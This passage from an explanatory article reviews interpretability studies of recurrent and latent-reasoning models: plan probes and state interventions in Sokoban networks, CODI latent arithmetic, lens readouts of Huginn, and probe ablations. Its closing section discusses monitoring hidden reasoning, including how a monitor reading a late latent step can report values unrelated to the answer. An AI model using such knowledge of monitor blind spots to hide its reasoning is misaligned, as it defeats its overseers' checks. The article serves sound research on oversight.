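The comparison somewhat favours the network, because after several updates the state at one square can reflect the whole board and the earlier moves, while the baseline probe gets only one or nine squares. A linear probe on the entire board would be a stricter baseline. Bush and colleagues used one to test a different hypothesis, that the network stores its next ten moves as an ordered list. Probes on a layer's entire state predicted those moves only slightly better than probes on the entire board, so the network seems to store its plan as a map of the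 squares rather than as a sequence of moves.

### What extra internal steps do

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and varied the number of idle moves at the start. Six idle moves (18 internal steps) raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 idle moves. The benefit was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network without idle moves pushed that box onto a target about four moves too early.

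The network also often walks in a circle before an irreversible push, and the plan that a probe decodes changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained it with a small bonus for standing still, it replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total number of moves it spent on the two stayed the same. The walking apparently served only to pass time.

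An average gain from idling could have a simple cause, such as a state that needs a few steps to settle at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues built levels that make this explanation less likely. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target at once cuts off another box at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no idle moves for corridors of two squares, two for corridors of ten and three for corridors of fourteen. Since the start of the level is the same in each case, a computation that spreads along the corridor explains why longer corridors take more steps, whereas a settling period doesn't.

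They also tracked the probes' predictions over five idle moves, or 15 internal steps, in 1,000 episodes. The F1 score rose for both variables. Because they had fitted the probes to states after the third internal step of a move, and the network's encoding can change from step to step, scores at the first and second steps may be too low. Comparing scores only at the third step of each move avoids this problem.

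The F1 score, which they treat as a measure of the plan's quality, measures agreement with what the network eventually did, so it can rise without the plan improving. Suppose a network switches at random between two equally good plans, with a 10% chance of switching at each internal step, and follows the one it holds at the end. A probe that read the current plan perfectly would agree with the eventual choice 52% of the time fifteen steps in advance and 90% of the time one step in advance. The evidence that the plans get better is that the network solves extra levels. The rising F1 score shows that the probed representation changes over the same period.

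### Writing a different plan into the state

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the cell state at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the vector for label $k$. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Left alone, the network takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every move, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control they added random vectors of similar length. The success rates, in per cent, were:

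| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. For the player's route, their success rate had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points across five sets of vectors, so some sets worked most of the time and others hardly ever. Disturbing the short route may be enough to make the player leave it, whatever the vector represents. The box interventions at layer 3 give the clearest result, because random vectors almost never produced the long route there.

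Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on difficult levels from the standard collection and not on levels built for the purpose. They changed the state at a single square, and only as far as needed to bring the probe's score for the new direction up to a threshold $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The last column below counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, because the network tended to refuse pushes that would ruin the level. All figures are in per cent.

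| Variable | Probe's F1 | Interventions that worked | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Player's direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The player's direction is fairly readable, yet changing it rarely changed where the player went in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, while the same kind of change worked more than 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' study. One reason may be that Taufeeque and colleagues, as they note, altered only one square and left contradictory information on the others. Another may be that the network derives the player's path from the box plan, which Bush and colleagues suspect because the box plans contain fewer mistakes. The next internal step would then recompute the player's direction from the boxes and undo the change. In the levels Bush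 and colleagues used to test changes to the player's direction, all the boxes and targets were in one region that the player could reach by either of two routes, so the box plan did not determine the route.

The two groups also differ on how the network finds its plan. Bush and colleagues, relying mainly on pictures of the decoded plans, compare the process to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They found no representation of such a value and no sign that the network holds several plans at once, and they conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. The interventions show that the box plan influences the moves, but they can't settle how the network finds that plan, because any procedure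 that produces such a plan would give the same result.

### Arithmetic in six hidden vectors

Many language models do better at multi-step problems when they first write out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some newer models replace the written steps with a fixed number of hidden vectors, or latent steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI, a method for training such models. One model learns both to write out the steps and to answer after six latent steps, and training makes its internal vectors just before the answer more similar between the two modes.

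The task is a chain of multiplications modulo 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 37 and the answer $s_3$ is 223 modulo 50, or 23. The main model was a small Transformer with three layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it can use the stored vectors of all the latent steps at the answer position, not just the last, so the full state at the end includes all these vectors.

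Linear probes decoded $s_2$ almost perfectly from the marker that opens the latent steps through the sixth step. Guessing $s_2$ from $x_2$ alone would be correct about 6% of the time. The probes could not decode the last input, $x_3$, during the latent steps, but could again at the answer. This suggests that the latent steps carry $s_2$ and that the answer position gets $x_3$ directly from the input.

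Liang and Pan then tested where the answer gets $s_2$. In one experiment they took two problems with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$, and replaced the vector at one position with the vector from the other problem. In another they stopped the answer position from consulting the latent steps and the two markers around them, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%, and then restored access to one position at a time. The results, in per cent, were:

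| Position | Answer switches to the other problem's | Accuracy with access to this position only |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Latent step 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Closing marker | 0 | 4 |

The two columns measure different things. Replacing the vector at the opening marker has the largest effect because it changes every later latent step, even though the answer position gets almost no information directly from that marker. Replacing the vector at step 5 has almost no effect because the answer position can still use the earlier copies. But when step 5 is the only copy available, the model answers correctly nearly half the time. The late vectors hold a usable copy of $s_2$ that the intact model hardly depends on. A probe alone would have given the same result at all six steps.

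When a chain had two intermediate values, both usually became readable. In chains of four or more operations, only the last one or two values were readable, even when there were 31 operations. This pattern changed little as the number of latent steps varied from one to twenty.

The arithmetic may explain this. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 has only five possible results, each produced by ten different running values, so earlier inputs affect the answer only through which of these five groups the running value was in. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values like this, so the answer depends mostly on the last few inputs. Modulo a prime such as 41, no input merges values. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, CODI's accuracy was 44% modulo 50 but 9% modulo 41, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable modulo 41.

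Liang and Pan fitted and tested the linear probes only on runs that ended in a correct answer, so the probes can't show whether a wrong answer follows from a missing intermediate value or from a failure to use one that is there. This selection may also make long problems look easier to decode, because correct runs probably include more sequences in which a late input merged many values, leaving a probe fewer possibilities to tell apart. With their other readout, they used all test inputs in the two-operation task and also found $s_2$ at every latent step, though with average probabilities of only 0.36 to 0.71.

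### One hidden state and two readouts

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to a vector from the middle of the computation. It resembles a linear probe, except that its weights are not fitted to the variable or the step. It works only if the state at that step encodes information in the form the output layer decodes.

In a depth-recurrent Transformer, this can vary within a single internal step. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn-3.5B, a language model that runs the same four blocks repeatedly before it produces a word. Each round through the four blocks is one internal step, and the first block receives the encoded input again in every round. Two further blocks, the coda, then prepare the state for the output layer. The researchers read each state with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes the state through the coda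 first.

The two readouts disagreed. In one arithmetic problem, the logit lens's top five words after the fourth block included "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave five digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". The coda normally receives the fourth block's output, so we would expect it to decode that output best. Someone using only the logit lens after every block would see the numbers disappear and return once per round, even though the model had not lost any information.

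Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning by comparing the same block across 16 rounds. They used 67 problems that the model got right, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and tracked how highly each lens ranked the intermediate result (here 6) and the answer (7). If the model computed one after the other, the intermediate result should rise first. But both rose quickly, with the answer ahead except for a brief reversal around round 6. The researchers found no clear evidence of a hidden chain of thought but did not rule one out.

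Both lenses can find an intermediate result only if the model represents it much like a word it is about to write. CODI's training encourages this, because the same model also learns to write the intermediate values. When Liang and Pan removed both the written-steps objective and the one that aligns the two modes, the readable trace disappeared. Huginn may compute intermediate results in a form that neither lens decodes. Linear probes fitted separately after each block and round would test this better.

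Stopping this model early gave little information. Without written steps, its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems was 3.1% with 4 rounds, 4.5% with 8 and 4.9% with 32, and it did not improve beyond that. The difference between 8 and 32 rounds is six problems out of 1,319. With written steps, the model scored 24.9% under strict marking. Because it fails 95% of the problems without written steps, an ablation can hardly lower its score, so these figures reflect the model's limits more than what each round does.

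### Zeroing the inputs of a probe

In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) added a recurrent state to an existing 27-billion-parameter language model. Each layer mixes about 3% of its previous output into its current computation, and the model can run up to four passes before it produces each word. Extra passes correct some answers and make others wrong. A probe on the state at the first generated word predicts whether the eventual answer will stay correct with additional passes.

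To find out what such a probe uses, an experimenter might freeze it, set some of its inputs to zero and see whether its predictions get worse. This doesn't ablate the network, because the network never receives the altered vector. Take again the state $(y, y)$ with a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Zeroing that coordinate in the probe's input ruins the prediction but can't change the network's answer. Zeroing the second has no effect on the probe, even if the network's readout depends on it. The test shows only which coordinates this probe relies on. To learn what the network relies on, the experimenter has to change the state inside the network and let the computation continue.

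The probe's success also needs a baseline. Hard questions probably produce fragile answers, so the probe could have some success even if the state encoded only the question's difficulty. Comparing it with a probe on the same model's vector at that word, with the recurrent state switched off, would show how much the recurrent state contributes.

Choosing the number of passes after the fact creates a similar problem. Aviss reports 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 46.0% for a model with matching training but no recurrent state. The higher figure comes from an oracle that picks the best number of passes for each question, and Aviss presents it as an upper bound. Picking this way raises the score partly by luck, since four independent random guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 68% of the time. The answers at the four depths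 are far from independent, but not all of the gain can be attributed to extra computation.

### Oversight of reasoning that nobody can read

When a model reasons in hidden vectors instead of text, people have no written steps to check. Liang and Pan note that this makes it difficult to verify whether the model is reasoning or using a shortcut. Taufeeque and colleagues are concerned with systems that learn to pursue goals through internal reasoning, since those goals may differ from the ones training was meant to instil.

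The Sokoban results support a limited kind of monitoring. The probe for box directions predicts pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy, and the interventions confirm that the network uses the information the probe decodes. But the experimenters knew the game and could guess which variables a plan would need. The results on goals are much weaker. The probe for the next target had the lowest F1 score in the study and almost no effect on behaviour, and the search for a value attached to each plan failed. Predicting where the boxes will go doesn't show which goal the network would pursue if its training goal and another goal called for different moves.

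A monitor for CODI could easily read the wrong step. When Liang and Pan replaced the vector at the sixth latent step with one from another problem, the model's answer never switched to that problem's answer. A monitor reading the sixth step would therefore have reported an intermediate value that had nothing to do with the model's answer. Reading the first two latent steps would be safer. Only the interventions show this, because the probes work equally well on all six steps.
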